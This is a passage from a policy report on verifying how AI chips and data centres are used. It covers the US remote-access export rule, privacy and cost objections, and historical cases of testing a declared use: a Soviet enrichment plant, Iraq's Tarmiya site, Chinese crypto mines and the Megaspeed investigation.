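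A different rule has required checks on some customers since 19 November 2026. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Commerce Department's export controls. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting the chips in third countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

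The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would take about 386 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers even clusters that would need about a year to reach it.

The rule also gives suppliers a reason to collect records a verifier would want. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers are expected to keep evidence of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule also applies to customers that train or provide models for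 restricted companies.

The rule depends mostly on who the customer is, not on whether the chips are training a model. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. An operator who claims this exemption is describing what its chips do, and BIS would find that as hard to check as any other verifier would.

BIS's authority to regulate rentals is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. BIS now says its rules have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority, passed the House of Representatives 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell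 & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill had not cleared the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers record customers' names and payment details | Existing practice |
| Suppliers check whether data centres serve restricted companies | US rule in force, legal authority disputed |
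| US providers verify the identity of all foreign customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never final |
| Malaysian data centres disclose GPU imports and power use | Announced by the trade minister |
| A central body adds up each customer's jobs across providers | Proposal |
| AI staff have regular confidential meetings with a verifier | Proposal |

The Malaysian plan would be especially useful for testing a declared use because it would give one government both the chip numbers and the electricity figures for the same sites.

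### Privacy and cost

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, objected to the 2024 proposal. Its *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* says that providers would have had to keep names, payment details and access times for long periods, possibly in conflict with European data-protection law. American customers would have had to prove they were American. Providers would also have had to tell the government about foreign customers who might be training certain large models, including details that US law lets the government obtain only through a subpoena or other legal process.

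Seferis and Fist would reduce the intrusion by reporting only large jobs and replacing names with codes. The codes don't fully resolve CDT's objection, because someone must be able to turn a code back into a name before an inspection. A high minimum size would protect people better. If the duty to report applied only to customers who rent 1,000 or more chips, it would affect very few individuals, and a law could still require a court order before anyone revealed a name.

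Cost is the other common objection. Crowell & Moring expect that the Remote Access Security Act could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the assumption that renting out computing is not an export. Seferis and Fist reply that providers already collect most of the necessary data. Their reply is convincing for the measurements but less so for ownership, since tracing a customer's parent companies takes staff and time, and a small rental company would have to spread that cost over far fewer customers than Microsoft or Amazon.

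## Past cases in which a declared use was tested

Few of the methods described so far have been tested against an operator with something to hide. The closest experience comes from nuclear intelligence, cryptocurrency mining and export controls on AI chips. In the Soviet case below, analysts had to work out how much power a known type of plant used, while inspectors in Iraq had to work out what a large electrical load was for, as a verifier would at a data centre.

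### A Soviet enrichment plant

A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Enrichment plants raise that share. In the 1950s the Soviet Union enriched uranium at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals by gaseous diffusion. This process uses so much electricity that the CIA could estimate a plant's output from its power supply.

The Soviet Union did not declare a use for its nuclear cities, so there was none to test. It built them in dense forest and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. The Soviet Union also classified information about electricity in the Urals.

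*The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Lowenhaupt's CIA colleague Charles Reeves found a photograph of the Urals power grid's control room in a Soviet magazine in August 1958. A diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them, with the names taped over. Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station because its connections matched a drawing in a trade journal, and he worked outwards from it to identify others. He used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, accounts from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons.

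One clue came from a Soviet book about the region's power industry, which gave the length of a new line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead.

In April 1959, Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site in July, and the images showed that his estimate was about 10% too high.

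Reeves calculated the flow through the lines that supplied the plant. The CIA's economic analysts instead estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted what everyone else used. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* estimates the region's capacity at about 6,500 MW. If all of it was in use, a 5% error in the 5,500 MW used by others would have changed the estimate for the plant by 275 MW. A verifier who tries to find a data centre in regional electricity statistics has the same difficulty.

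The power estimate was useful because the CIA already knew what kind of plant it was. Reeves also found that an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but he couldn't tell from this what the complex did. The U-2 photographs showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* reports that in December 1949 the US Secretary of State refused a plan to photograph the Urals from the air, almost ten years before the U-2 flight that took those photographs.

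### Iraq's "transformer factory" at Tarmiya

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear sites and open them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq said its site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, made electrical transformers. It had given a different explanation to the Yugoslav company that built the site. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement*, the company believed the buildings would hold heavy machine tools for making military equipment, which would also have explained why they needed so much electricity.

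Tarmiya was really a uranium enrichment plant that used electromagnetic separation. In this method, a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly different path from the rest. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then abandoned it.

Iraq had removed the equipment by the time inspectors arrived in May 1991, but the site's electrical supply was still evidence. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, says that the huge load and the many identical distribution cabinets did not fit a transformer factory. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe a main hall of 80 by 120 metres with a transformer building on either side. One transformer building had 64 doors, with a 1 MW transformer behind each. A 175 MW substation supplied them.

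This was enough to cast serious doubt on the declared use. Together with the layout of the hall, it also suggested electromagnetic separation, but an empty hall could not prove it. The proof came from several other sources over the next few weeks:

- A defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project.
- American veterans of the wartime programme studied the inspectors' photographs of the buildings.
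- Reconnaissance images showed Iraqis digging up and moving large discs, which turned out to be magnets.
- On 28 June, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound, saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back, and chased and photographed them.

On 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began, Iraq declared its enrichment programme.

The capacity of Tarmiya's 175 MW substation would have been a poor guide to how much uranium the plant had enriched. The main hall had room for 70 separators, but only eight were running when the war began. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams, enriched to an average of 4%, far below the level needed for a bomb.

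Foreign governments had missed the site's purpose for more than four years. Construction began in September 1986, under a contract worth over $100 million. Davis and Kay say that intelligence agencies and independent experts had overlooked electromagnetic separation as a route to a bomb. The IAEA was inspecting Iraq twice a year, but only the declared nuclear material at another site. Tarmiya also gave little away from above. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, says that it had no security fence and that its power came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. (FAS gives that substation's capacity as 150 MW. Davis and Kay place the 175 MW one on the site itself.)

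Iraq split its orders, which made the purchasing records less useful as evidence. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, but Iraq bought only about 40, from seven foreign companies, and then made its own copies. One supplier accepted a letter saying that the equipment was for radio-frequency heating and testing. The Yugoslav builders noticed that their Iraqi supervisor often had to consult someone else on technical questions, and they concluded that another company, probably from Western Europe, was behind the project. Interviews with the builders might have revealed these consultations, but the builders would have given the wrong explanation for them.

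### Mines that posed as data centres

In May 2021, the Development and Reform Commission of Inner Mongolia, a Chinese region with cheap coal power, asked the public to report cryptocurrency mines. Its notice specifically included mines that falsely declared themselves to be data centres to get favourable terms for electricity, land and tax.

The authorities already had full access to the electricity accounts, which presumably showed large, steady loads, as an honest data centre's would. An inspector could have told a mine from a data centre by opening a few machines, since an ordinary data centre has no use for mining ASICs, but first had to know which sites to visit. Asking for tips was one way to find them. Later that year, officials in Jiangsu and Zhejiang used connections to mining pools (see the section on network traffic).

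A request for tips is weaker evidence than the inspectors' accounts from Iraq. It shows that officials thought the practice was common enough to need a campaign, but it does not show how they exposed any particular mine or how many they missed.

### Megaspeed's chips and customers

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, alleged that the company had either sent chips to China or let Chinese companies use them elsewhere. Shilov reports that Megaspeed grew out of an offshore unit of the Chinese gaming company 7Road and spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Business Today's *US moves to blacklist Singapore AI firm at centre of Nvidia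 scandal* says Alibaba was reportedly one of Megaspeed's largest customers.

The two allegations require different evidence. If the chips went to China, an inventory of the declared sites should show them missing. If they stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese company rented them, the chips would all be present and the verifier would need the rental contracts.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025. Singapore started its own investigation in February 2025 into what the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) calls potential false declarations about server purchases. The Straits Times'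 *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, when US officials came to check on the company's chips.

In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the company's local subsidiary and found server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked, but no GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). An unnamed official told the newspaper that investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) cites shipping records showing that the subsidiary had imported H100s and other Nvidia hardware. But the subsidiary uses an office in Jakarta and rents space on an industrial estate outside the city, so chips missing from one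 address could be at another.

At $40,000 per chip, including servers, $2 billion would have bought Megaspeed about 50,000 chips, and running them all would take about 50 MW. Electricity bills from the data centres where it rents space would show whether it was using close to that much power. They would not show who the customers were, and a low figure might only mean that the chips were still in storage.

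Megaspeed says it does "legitimate and lawful business", according to Hindustan Times' *Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request* (2026). The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that the company also says it cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs. Malaysian officials have visited data centres used by Megaspeed's affiliate in Malaysia, but the country's trade ministry says the visits were routine and did not clear the company.

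The case was still open in late November 2026. US authorities had not disclosed any charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Singapore's police had found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations, but were still investigating the company and six other people.

On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling them controlled goods. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials will presume that applications should be refused. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any took place. A government can restrict future sales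 because of such a risk without having established where the chips are.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Access | Time taken | What power contributed | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | None on the ground | About 12 years from the start of construction to a good power estimate | The size of a known plant | Aerial photographs confirmed the estimate |
| Tarmiya | Inspections after a war, with frequent obstruction | Over four years undetected, then under eight weeks | Serious doubt about the declared use | A defector, the magnets and Iraq's own admission |
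| Chinese mines | Full access for the government | Not known | Large loads, but not their purpose | Tips, pool connections and site visits |
| Megaspeed | Inspections in several countries | About two years so far, unresolved | Nothing made public | None yet |

Access let inspectors at Tarmiya learn more in two months than foreign governments had in four years. Access has helped less with Megaspeed, partly because chips are much easier to move than an enrichment plant. A single magnet from Tarmiya weighed over 50 tons, while a van can carry several AI servers. Investigators can also return to a building years later, but an inventory of chips may be out of date within days.

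In both nuclear cases, power data was most useful when combined with knowledge of the process, just as a data centre's meter reading is more useful alongside a chip inventory.

### The covers that nobody found

These cases are a biased sample, because a cover story usually enters the public record only after it fails. If investigators have exposed three false declarations, the record looks the same whether there were three in total or three hundred, so the cases can't provide a detection rate. They can't provide a false-alarm rate either, because few people write about a suspicious site whose declared use turned out to be true.

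Luck also played a part. Early in the Gulf War, a US plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building. Hundreds of people then rushed to remove equipment, which showed the Americans that the site was important. Without the war, no inspectors would have been in the building.

The known cases probably also over-represent large sites. Davis and Kay worried that Iraq still had a hidden centrifuge plant, because Iraq admitted importing materials that were more sophisticated than the centrifuges it handed over. Centrifuges are small and fairly easy to conceal. The same bias would apply to AI, where a 100 MW site is much more likely to attract attention than a hundred sites of 1 MW.

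Random inspections could avoid some of this bias. If inspectors examined 59 randomly chosen sites and found no hidden training run, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of sites had one, by the same arithmetic as for racks. They would need to examine about 600 sites to show with the same confidence that the share was below 0.5%, the base rate assumed earlier. Both figures assume that the inspectors would recognise a hidden run.

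The sources on these cases contain no confirmed example of a large AI training run hidden behind another declared use. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because it does not rest on a systematic search of court records, enforcement notices or news in other languages. The nearest example comes from a letter in which US Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. That dispute is about who was allowed to use the chips, and MeriTalk's account of the letter does not suggest that anyone passed off the sites as something other than data centres.

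Operators also had little reason to hide a training run until recently. The European Commission's full enforcement powers date from August 2026, and the US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect that November. Operators who want to avoid such rules now have a stronger motive to use a cover story, so the lack of confirmed cases before 2026 is weak evidence of how common cover stories will become.
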